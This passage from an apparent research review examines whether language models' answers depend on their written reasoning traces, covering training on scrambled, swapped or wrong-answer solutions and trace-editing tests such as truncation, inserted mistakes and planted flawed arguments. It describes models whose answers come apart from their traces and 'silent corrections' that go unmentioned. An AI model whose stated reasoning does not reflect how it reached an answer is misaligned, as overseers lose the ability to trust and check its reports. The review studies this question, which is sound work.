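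It's less clear that the scrambled block is useful. The opening sentences of a solution tend to be the easiest, since they start from numbers given in the problem. In a problem with 15 operations, 30% of the solution is at most about five sentences. The answer-only model gets 98.2% of five-operation problems right without writing any steps, so the shuffled model might work out the opening quantities without writing them down and use only the readable steps. The Parmesan error is evidence against this, since 5 looks like a value taken from the wrong place in the block, but it is only one example. A model trained on solutions with the opening deleted would be a good comparison, but Puduppully and colleagues don't report one.

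They also compare models with different training, which measures usefulness. They don't edit traces to see whether the answers change, and they don't claim to have measured causal faithfulness. The 30% model most likely still depends on its trace. To solve long problems without relying on it, the model would need an ability that neither the answer-only model nor the swapped model learned with the same architecture.

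Heavier scrambling makes training on traces worse than training on answers alone. The model trained on fully scrambled solutions scores 66.6% on the mixed set, below both the answer-only model and the model trained on other problems' solutions, even though its training traces contained every number in the right solution. Random order removes much of the benefit of writing out steps, because a result may appear before the steps that lead to it. On the longer problems, the models trained with 75% and 100% scrambling usually fail to stop writing, which explains why they can score below a model that always answers 0. He et al. scrambled the finished traces of ordinary reasoning models on competition math and found that this lowered accuracy as much as erasing the traces.

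### Right answers after invalid traces

The correct-trace model also writes invalid traces before right answers, although it trained only on valid ones. This hardly ever happens on problems of familiar length. At 15 operations, 20 of its 4,047 right answers (0.5%) follow an invalid trace. The share rises to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. The full counts for the problems with 23 operations are:

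| | Valid trace | Invalid trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1,626 | 750 | 2,376 |
| Wrong answer | 109 | 1,611 | 1,720 |
| Total | 1,735 | 2,361 | 4,096 |

The 31.6% is 750 of 2,376 correct answers, so the other 68.4% had valid traces. But the model answered correctly after 94% of its valid traces (1,626 of 1,735) and 32% of its invalid ones (750 of 2,361). Knowing whether a trace is valid therefore helps a lot in predicting whether this model's answer is right, even on the longest problems. These problems all have the same number of operations, so differences in length can't explain the gap.

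The same calculation for three lengths shows what changes as the problems get longer (in percent):

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that are valid | 98.8 | 80.2 | 42.4 |
| Right answers after a valid trace | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| Right answers after an invalid trace | 40.8 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Trace validity among correct answers | 99.5 | 92.5 | 68.4 |

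Between 20 and 23 operations, trace validity among correct answers falls by 24 points, while accuracy hardly changes after either valid or invalid traces. Validity falls almost entirely because the model writes fewer valid traces. Puduppully and colleagues are right that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer. They also write that the correlation between validity and correctness drops, but their counts don't support this over the whole range. The usual correlation coefficient for a two-by-two table rises from 0.59 at 15 operations to 0.69 at 20, then falls to 0.62 at 23.

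Most of the 109 wrong answers after traces that the checker marked valid probably follow from errors it missed, rather than from the model ignoring a good derivation. The checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. In one example, the number of bones in a zoo area is the sum of three products, one for each kind of animal. The trace multiplies the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passes because it uses the right six numbers and its arithmetic is correct. The result is 22 instead of 20, and the model answers 22. This kind of error accounts for all 20 such wrong answers at 15 operations and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations.

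### How an answer survives a wrong step

The 750 correct answers that followed invalid traces also need explaining, since a wrong step should lead to a wrong answer. Puduppully and colleagues sorted these cases by what had gone wrong in the trace.

| Problem with the trace | Cases |
|---|---|
| It doesn't parse | 352 |
| It uses a name wrongly, for example before defining it | 14 |
| A step uses the wrong input but gets the right value | 234 |
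| A step gets a wrong value, and a later step multiplies it by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reaches the last step, and the answer is still right | 20 |
| Other | 11 |

Multiplication by zero is the easiest case to follow. In one problem, the model has to find the number of cells in a cheetah whose only kind of organ is the mitral valve. It should multiply the number of mitral valves by the number of cells in each one, but it uses the number of cells in a pericardium, a different organ. The cheetah has 0 mitral valves, so the product is 0 with either number.

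An error can also cancel out. In another trace, the model computes the number of animals in a park as 15 instead of 6. A later quantity is 5 more than this number, and the answer is 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 regardless of the number of animals, so the product is still 45, which leaves the correct remainder of 22 when divided by 23.

In examples like these, the answer is the value from the trace's last step, and nothing suggests that the model found it another way. The written steps contain a mistake that doesn't affect the result, so these traces are invalid but could well be faithful. Even a trace that doesn't parse may be close to a valid one. One such trace fails because the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had earlier named with a small u. The 31.6% therefore shouldn't be read as how often the model gets answers independently of its trace.

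The figure is also partly due to iGSM itself. Zeros are common, there are only 23 possible values, and quantities often coincide, so a wrong step can easily leave the answer correct. We expect fewer right answers to survive in problems with larger and more varied numbers.

These errors are hard to notice. Of the 750 invalid traces, 384 (51.2%) pass every check that needs only the trace itself, including the arithmetic, and fail only when compared with the problem. None of the 750 has a plain arithmetic error as its first fault, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have found very little wrong.

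Accuracy on long problems varies considerably between training runs. A second run of the same recipe scored 47.3% on problems with 23 operations, against 58.0% for the run behind all the figures above. In both runs, 68% of correct answers had valid traces, compared with 71% in a third run with twice as many training steps, so this result is fairly stable. All three models are weaker than the original. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations were correct in every step, compared with 39.7% here. A model as good as theirs would write fewer invalid traces, and probably a smaller share of its correct answers would follow invalid traces. The second runs of the swapped models agree with the first to within two points. The two runs of the 30% shuffled model differ by up to 5.5 points, slightly more than the five that Puduppully and colleagues state.

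### Steps that the question doesn't need

Readers can also draw conclusions from a valid trace that it doesn't support. The correct-trace model almost never computes a quantity it doesn't need, such as the number of walruses. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the model plans its solution before writing it. But the model may only be copying the form of its training solutions, which never contained unneeded steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the correct-trace model.

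They also changed the question while leaving the rest of the problem alone. The training problems always ask for the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, the one that no other quantity depends on. If the question instead asks for the number of salivary glands per manatee, a model that plans would stop at step 3. The correct-trace model sometimes goes on to compute the organ totals, though it almost never adds the walruses. Across all problems, at least 89% of the unneeded quantities it computed were steps toward answering the original question.

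When the question changes, the share of correct solutions with an unneeded step rises from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems with more to leave out. More than 90% of the correct solutions therefore still contain only what the new question needs, so Puduppully and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the model stops avoiding unneeded steps. The model tends to work toward the end of the graph, but it can usually select the right steps as well.

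The model trained on unneeded steps also did better than the correct-trace model on the longest problems, though it did worse at 15 operations. At 23 operations, it scored 68.7% and 67.0% in two runs, compared with 58.0% and 47.3% for two runs of the correct-trace recipe. This is probably because the extra steps, whose values don't affect the answers, made its training solutions longer, so it had already been trained to write traces as long as 23-operation problems require.

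## Long written reasoning with wrong answers or altered numbers

The maze and grade-school models wrote the same kind of corrupted trace at test time as they had seen in training, which a program confirmed by checking their output. No such program exists for ordinary written reasoning. In two studies from 2025, pretrained models learned from long solutions with wrong answers or altered numbers and still did well on new problems. These results aren't equivalent to the maze results, because a model can train on wrong arithmetic and still write correct arithmetic when tested. In that case, its accuracy shows that it tolerates bad training data, and its answers aren't decoupled from its traces.

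### Damaging 4,618 long solutions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 4,618 math solutions with correct final answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Each begins with a long "thought", in which QwQ tries approaches, checks its work and backtracks, and ends with a tidy step-by-step solution. Li and colleagues then trained other copies of Qwen on damaged versions of this data.

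The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 harder problems), and the average over these and two other competition benchmarks.

| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Undamaged solutions | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
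| 50% of digits randomized | 87.6 | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All words like "wait" removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 82.0 | 26.7 | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 84.2 | 26.7 | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

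(Li and colleagues print an average of 56.7 for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Li and colleagues also trained the model on a similar number of QwQ solutions that ended in wrong answers. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with correct solutions, and 2.5 of those points came from AIME, where the model solved 9 problems instead of 12. Shuffling all the steps lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, and replacing them lowered it by 21.8. Li and colleagues conclude that learning depends on the structure of a long trace and little on the content of its steps. Both 2025 studies used open models from 2024, so the scores describe what models of that time could do.

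### What a wrong training answer changes

The earlier experiments corrupted only the trace and kept the right answer, so a model could score full marks by imitating its training data perfectly, bad traces included. If the training solutions have wrong answers, perfect imitation scores zero. In the pencil problem, the model would get 22 for 4 × 6, carry the error through and answer 25. If it instead gives the correct answer, 27, it has not followed its training data, and the simplest explanation is that it wrote correct steps.

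The two kinds of data also affect the link between trace and answer differently. If the trace reaches 25 but the training answer is 27, the training loss penalizes copying from the trace, so the model has to get 27 some other way. If the training answer is also 25, the loss rewards copying. Training on wrong solutions that match their wrong answers therefore doesn't push the model to decouple its answer from its trace, and may strengthen the dependence.

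In their GSM8K experiment, Misra and colleagues corrupted the trace, the answer, or both. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy fell most when correct traces came with wrong answers, less when both were wrong, and least when only the trace was wrong. The first two results fit this account. A model that has learned to follow a sound derivation with a different number will answer wrongly however good its derivation is. A model trained on wrong traces with matching wrong answers can still reach the right answer if it happens to write correct steps.

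These scores and those from Li and colleagues' wrong-answer run don't show what the trained models' traces looked like. Li and colleagues don't report checking their trained model's solutions step by step, or counting the wrong steps in the training solutions. A solution thousands of tokens long can reach a wrong answer through a single mistake. The run measures how well the model tolerates wrong final answers in its training data, and isn't evidence that it reasons wrongly and answers correctly.

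### Random digits

The digit experiment looks more like a real test of corrupted steps, because it puts false statements like "1 + 1 = 3" into the training data. The model's score fell only 4.3 points when 70% of the digits were randomized, but it collapsed when all of them were.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a share c of the digits is replaced by random digits from 0 to 9. A random digit is right one time in ten, so at any given position

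p(right digit) = 1 − 0.9c

p(any particular wrong digit) = 0.1c

With c = 0.7, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly and chose the most probable digit at each position would write correct arithmetic. With c = 1, all ten digits are equally likely, so the right one can't be learned from their frequencies. This is an idealized case, since the model has to work out the right digit from surrounding text that is also damaged. But Qwen2.5 could already do arithmetic before this training, and the scores follow the predicted pattern, staying nearly flat up to 70% corruption and then collapsing.

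Li and colleagues don't say whether they also randomized the digits of the final answers. They probably did, because training on random steps followed by intact solutions would hardly lower accuracy to 2.7%. In that case, the model trained with 70% of digits randomized can't have randomized digits in its own answers at the same rate. If it had, even one-digit answers would have been right only 37% of the time, but it scored 85.6% on MATH500. It would be strange for a model to write the right digits in its answers and random ones in its steps.

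So this model most likely wrote mostly correct arithmetic despite being trained on wrong arithmetic. Li and colleagues don't report checking this, although a calculator could verify many of the equations in the model's output. As published, the digit experiment also measures tolerance of corrupted training data.

### Disordered steps do reappear

For two kinds of structural damage, Li and colleagues describe what the trained models wrote. Both kinds moved whole steps but kept the words inside each step in order, unlike the token scrambling in the grade-school experiments. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", with nothing before it to reconsider. The models trained on steps from other problems referred to earlier approaches that didn't exist, or announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

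These models did reproduce the corruption in their own traces. The one trained on fully shuffled traces still solved 81.8% of MATH500, so many of its right answers must have followed disordered reasoning. If a trace is invalid when its steps refer to things that aren't there, then the model's answers are decoupled from the validity of its traces. The evidence for this decoupling is a keyword count and some examples, which is much looser than the formal checks Puduppully and colleagues used.

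Li and colleagues, however, damaged only the thought and left the solution after it intact. A model trained on this data learns to write a disordered thought, then a coherent derivation, then the answer. The answer can come from the derivation, which is also part of the trace. Before any of this training, the model already solved 84.8% of MATH500 with responses averaging under 700 tokens, so it didn't need the long thought for most of these problems.

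The run with all steps deleted is a baseline for whether the thought is useful, because its training examples contain only the tidy solution. It averaged 49.5%. Adding a thought with shuffled steps raised the average to 56.1%, while adding steps from other problems lowered it to 44.5%. Both differences were in the same direction on all four benchmarks. Relevant steps seem to help somewhat even in the wrong order, while irrelevant steps seem to do harm. The grade-school models showed a similar contrast between lightly scrambled solutions and other problems' solutions. This evidence is only suggestive, because each condition had one run and two of the benchmarks are very small.

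### Solutions that all end in wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested whether wrong model-written solutions could be better training data than correct human ones. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, write 64 solutions to each problem. They trained small models on human solutions, model-written solutions with right final answers, or model-written solutions with wrong final answers.

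The experiments used math problems from GSM8K and MATH, and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the highest percentage of correct answers in each case. The "No training" results come from the better of two ways of prompting the original model. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Task and model | No training | Human solutions | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers |
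|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 52 | 53 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 38 | 21 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 34 | 18 |

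On GSM8K, training on wrong-answer solutions beat training on human ones by 11 points for Gemma and 20 for Llama, with only 594 examples of each kind. The leads on MATH are much smaller. These comparisons use the best test score reached at any point in training, which is generous. Llama's lead on MATH disappears when scores are averaged over the whole run, with 15% after wrong-answer training and 17% after human solutions. Gemma's lead is small but repeatable, at 18.3% against 16.2% over five training runs.

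On Countdown, right-answer solutions worked about twice as well as wrong-answer ones. Chandra and colleagues accept that correctness matters when both kinds of solution come from the same source. (They also report gains on a programming benchmark, but there the prompt asks for nothing except code, so there is no trace separate from the answer.)

They scored all test outputs by final answer, or by test cases for code, because reading every solution by hand wasn't practical. Like Li and colleagues' wrong-answer run, this study measures whether models can learn from flawed solutions, but it doesn't show that the trained models wrote flawed solutions before their right answers.

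### Familiar wording and partly correct steps

One of the two explanations Chandra and colleagues offer is that model-written text is easier for the student model to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write anyway. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on model-written ones, whether their answers were right or wrong. When the 27B model reworded the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B.

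The rewording result supports the closeness explanation, but closeness may not have caused the gain. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, barely changed (from 3.996 to 3.873). In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the reworded solution also ends with the exact closing sentence specified in the prompt, while the human original doesn't, so some of the gain may come from teaching the answer format.

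The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many good steps. In one problem, a student picks four courses from six, including English and at least one of two math courses. A wrong-answer solution splits this into the right three cases but counts 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 instead of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A right-answer solution counts one case three times and gets 9 by luck. Chandra and colleagues examined ten solutions of each kind from each of two larger models. Thirteen of the 20 wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems, while 6 of the 20 right-answer solutions had fundamentally wrong reasoning. These were training solutions, so the inspection doesn't show what the student models wrote.

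To find the limits of this tolerance, they asked the 27B model for solutions in which every step was wrong. One such problem has 24 lemons making 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons, later divides by a cube root, and arrives at 9.26 (the answer is 3). Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score fell steadily as such solutions replaced good ones in its training data:

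| Share of fully flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, % | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

The fully flawed solutions had about the same starting loss as the good ones (0.59 against 0.57), so familiar wording can't be enough by itself. The second explanation fits this result better, since these solutions lack correct steps. But they also lack correct answers, and a model that imitated them perfectly would get almost everything wrong whether or not its steps affected its answers. Pairing the same invented formulas with right answers would separate the effect of wrong steps from that of wrong answers. Bhambri and colleagues used that kind of pairing, but mostly on questions that their models could answer without steps.

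### Repeating the comparison in 2026

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger version of the wrong-answer comparison. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems, giving 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Averaged over five math benchmarks, and using the standard training loss, the scores were:

| Model | Before training | Right-answer solutions | Wrong-answer solutions |
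|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these models and two training losses, models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. Yu and colleagues propose that such training mainly teaches a model to organize what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. In support, they found that training larger Qwen3 models only on problems they could already solve helped about as much as training on a random selection.

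They also judge the trained models by their answers, without checking the steps. In one test, they gave Qwen3-4B-Base the same problems used in its training. It answered 13.1% correctly before training, 34.6% after training on wrong answers to those problems, and 36.4% after training on right ones. The model hadn't just memorized the wrong answers. This is better evidence than benchmark scores that models can train on flawed solutions without repeating the flaws, though the steps were not checked.

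Yu and colleagues caution that many of their wrong-answer solutions are nearly correct. In their example, the model has to multiply the fractions 8/4, 12/8 and so on up to 2008/2004, where almost everything cancels. The solution uses the right method but starts counting from 2 instead of 1, and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A result from data like this doesn't show how training on traces that are nonsense or about another problem would turn out.

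Two other papers reach different conclusions about filtering. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3%. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so this doesn't show that the wrong traces were as good as the right ones. *EntroCoT* (2026) targets solutions with right answers and wrong steps, a naturally occurring version of the corrupted traces in the earlier experiments. Filtering the training data for these faults raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy by 2.71%, which suggests that wrong steps do some harm even when the final answer is right.

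## Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

To measure whether an answer depended on the trace before it, researchers keep the question the same, change the trace and let the model answer again. The experiments described so far don't show this, because they compare the accuracy of separately trained models or check whether their traces are valid.

### Four ways to edit a trace

Lanham and colleagues tried four such edits in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using questions from eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. Later studies have reused the four edits.

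The truncation test cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and required an immediate answer. In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model then wrote the rest of the trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model computed 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

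In the paraphrasing test, a model without access to the question reworded the opening sentences of the trace, and the original model continued from there. The filler test replaced the whole trace with a string of dots.

They summarize the truncation and mistake tests with a score called the area over the curve. It is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over all the places where the cut or the mistake can fall. Zero means that the edit never changes the answer. Five of the eight tasks show the range:

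| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace, % | Accuracy with a trace, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

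How much a model's answer depends on its trace doesn't match how much the trace improves accuracy. On LogiQA, writing a trace raises accuracy by only about one point, yet editing the trace changes the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, traces lower accuracy, but the answers still depend on them to some degree.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models of a given size changed their answers more often when the sums were harder. This may be because a model relies on its trace mainly when it can't answer without one.

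### What an unchanged answer can mean

A model may be using its trace even if its answer stays the same after an edit. After an inserted mistake, the model may correct the error in the sentences that follow. After a truncation, the remaining sentences may already contain the result. For example, if the pencil trace loses only a closing sentence that repeats "27", a model that copies its answer from the trace will still answer 27.

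Paraphrasing a trace keeps its meaning, so an unchanged answer is consistent with both a model that follows the meaning and one that ignores the trace. When Lanham and colleagues paraphrased traces, accuracy barely changed. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but not evidence about whether the model used the content.

In their filler test, dots did not improve accuracy at any length, which suggests that extra tokens alone didn't help that model. But that model had never trained on dots, whereas the small maze models had trained on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant logs and could have learned to compute while writing them. The filler result therefore doesn't apply to the maze models.

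A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edit may simply have confused the model. Lanham and colleagues point out that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning to compare it with their results.

### Direct and indirect effects

Paul and colleagues give formulas for the direct and indirect effects described earlier. Write Y₀₀ for the answer to the original question after the original trace, Y₀₁ for the answer to the original question after the trace of an altered question, and Y₁₀ for the answer to the altered question after the original trace. Then

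indirect effect = average of [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)]

direct effect = average of [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)]

The formulas make sense if Acc always means agreement with the right answer to the original question. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right with its own traces. With the same questions but traces from altered questions, it still gets 30 right. With altered questions but the original traces, it gives the right answer to the original question 80 times. The indirect effect is 90 − 30 = 60 points and the direct effect is 90 − 80 = 10 points, so this model mostly follows its trace. A model that ignored its trace would still score 90 when only the traces changed and close to 0 when only the questions changed, so its indirect effect would be 0 and its direct effect about 90.

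On the GSM8K word problems, Paul and colleagues found an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0 for ChatGPT, but 21.0 and 30.0 for GPT-4. When they read GPT-4's outputs, they found that it treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. Its answer stayed the same because it repaired the trace. The formula can't distinguish this from an answer that never needed the trace, so these scores alone don't show that GPT-4 depends much less on its trace than ChatGPT does.

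The indirect effect also can't exceed the model's accuracy, so an inaccurate model scores low however much it relies on its trace. This affects how to read their finding that ChatGPT's indirect effect falls from 65.6 on two-step problems to 25 on seven-step ones. They take the fall as a sign of less faithful reasoning on longer problems, but it could also come from lower accuracy, since models tend to solve fewer long problems.

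The score also depends on which model wrote the traces. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 15.3 with its own traces and 2.6 with traces from GPT-4.

### Reasoning models often repair the edit

Repair is even more common in models trained specifically to write long traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on 600 math problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at one of five points, changed the last remaining step and let the model continue. Their seven edits include a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

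They sampled eight continuations per edit and counted a recovery when at least five gave the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. After a paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. After an unrelated opening about bias in machine learning, the same model continued on that topic for a few steps before identifying it as unrelated.

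These answers hardly changed, but the models clearly reacted to what was in their traces. Inserting Wikipedia text made traces 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model. Adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated opening early in the trace raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points. Recording only the final answers would have missed most of these effects.

Paraphrasing, the mildest edit, lowered accuracy most consistently, unlike in the earlier chat model. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of expressions of doubt, which make up about 15% of sentences in unedited traces and about 7% in paraphrased ones. The models then continued in the more confident style and stopped checking their work. The wording therefore affected accuracy, though probably not because it contained a hidden answer.

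None of this predicts how a swapped-trace model would respond to irrelevant text. An ordinary reasoning model has to recover from an irrelevant passage to get back to the problem, but a swapped-trace model writes such passages every time and was not trained to correct them.

### Fine-tuning on answers

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how much an answer depends on the trace. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense or math questions. The study then prompted the models for step-by-step traces on four test sets and edited those traces. Except for GSM8K, the training examples contained only questions and answers, so the models practised answering directly but did not train on corrupted traces.

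After fine-tuning on CosmosQA (everyday reading comprehension) or MedQA (medical exams), the Llama model more often gave the same answer when Lobo and colleagues cut its trace short or replaced the later steps with filler. They conclude that its traces became less faithful. The result held for three sizes of the small matrices that their fine-tuning method trains. GPT-4 barely changed, perhaps because a larger model needs less adjustment to learn a new task.

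The fine-tuned Llama model may depend less on its later steps partly because those steps add little. In one published example, it repeats nearly the same sentence about a patient's painful eye in step after step. Cutting a trace like that in half removes little information, so the answer would probably stay the same.

Their paraphrasing results also don't fit well with the idea that the model ignores its trace, because a model that did so wouldn't change its answer when the trace was reworded. After the same fine-tuning, rewording the trace changed the Llama model's answer more often on average. Lobo and colleagues count this as less faithful too, because an answer should follow the logic of a trace and not its wording.

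### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including math, code and law, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. They counted only problems where that argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

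To pass, a model must meet three conditions. Its original trace and answer must agree with each other. Its new trace and answer must also agree, including with the planted argument, unless the model points out what was wrong before changing course. And the planted argument must change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Across twelve open models, about half of the cases passed. For two model families, they tested several stages of training:

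| Training | MiMo-7B, % passed | Olmo-3-7B, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32 | 50.93 |

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, so the drop may come from combining the two. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding format and correct answers does nothing to keep a trace consistent with its answer.

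Most of the recorded failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument, and a lack of causal influence was the second most common, so these drops do not show a loss of dependence. A typical inconsistency is a silent correction, in which the model drops the flawed argument and reaches a different answer without mentioning the flaw. Average scores were lowest in code (24%) and math (28%), where a model has the best chance of discovering that an argument is wrong, while legal questions averaged 70%.

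A model can fail the third condition even if it openly corrects the planted error. If it explains the error and returns to its original conclusion, neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. A model could therefore score lower on this measure by getting better at catching mistakes.

### Training answers to follow the trace

Some researchers train models to depend more on their traces. Paul and colleagues trained one small model to write traces and another to answer from them. They trained the answering model on altered traces paired with the different answers those traces support. They also trained it to be less likely to give the right answer after a wrong trace. On StrategyQA, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's indirect effect to 39.9, compared with 32.2 under ordinary training.

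Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, use a similar idea in a single model. For each question, they keep the ordinary example and add one in which another model has written a trace that leads to a different answer. The added example uses that different answer as its training answer, so the answer still follows from the trace. Two further sets of examples keep the trace and answer, but one adds a misleading hint to the question and the other removes the question.

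This teaches the opposite of corrupted-trace training. Take the question about 4 boxes of pencils with the trace for 5 boxes, which reaches 33. The loss on the answer is then

counterfactual training: −log p(33 | question, trace that reaches 33)

corrupted-trace training: −log p(27 | question, trace that reaches 33)

In the counterfactual data, the same question appears once with a trace that leads to 27 and the answer 27, and once with a trace that leads to 33 and the answer 33. A model that ignores the trace can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2 (about 0.69), while a model that uses the trace can bring the loss close to zero. In the corrupted data, the answer is 27 whatever the trace contains, so a model can ignore the trace without increasing its loss.

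Wang and colleagues' method also differs from corrupted-trace training because it doesn't teach the model to write altered traces. It computes the loss on the altered examples for the answer tokens only.

As a second measure, they apply a mask at test time that stops the answer tokens from drawing directly on the question but still lets them draw on the trace. In multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible. The table shows what each part contributes for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy. Higher values mean more dependence on the trace for the first three scores, and more direct influence from the question for the last.

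| Version | Filler | Truncation | Altered trace | Altered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Mask only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| Training and mask | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

Nearly all the gain on filler and truncation comes from the mask. This is nearly guaranteed, because a model that can't access the question will perform poorly once dots replace the trace. The counterfactual training reduces the influence of the altered question but hardly changes whether the model can answer without its trace.

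Before any of this training, the model scores 0.962 when the trace supports another answer, but only 0.042 when dots replace the trace. Its answers therefore seem to depend almost completely on the trace in the first test but hardly at all in the second. These results are compatible because the model can answer these easy questions directly, but also follows a trace that supports a different answer. So a single edit is not enough to show whether a model's answers depend on its traces.

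### The missing experiment on a swapped-trace model

None of these tests used a model trained on corrupted traces. Valmeekam, Bhambri, Puduppully and their colleagues did train such models, but they do not report editing the traces the models wrote, so we lack the most direct evidence on whether such a model's answers depend on its traces.

The experiment would be cheap to run on the maze and grade-school models, because programs can generate and check everything it needs. The model first writes its usual irrelevant trace and answers. The experimenter then gives it the same problem again with one of four replacements in place of that trace and has it write only the answer:

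- another irrelevant trace, which the model wrote for a different problem
- the correct trace for the problem
- filler of the same length as the original trace
- nothing, so that the answer follows the question directly

The model should pick its most probable token at every step, so that answers don't vary by chance. For each replacement, the experimenter records accuracy and how often the answer matches the original. Repeating the edits with a model trained on correct traces would show how much these two measures change when a model does use its trace.

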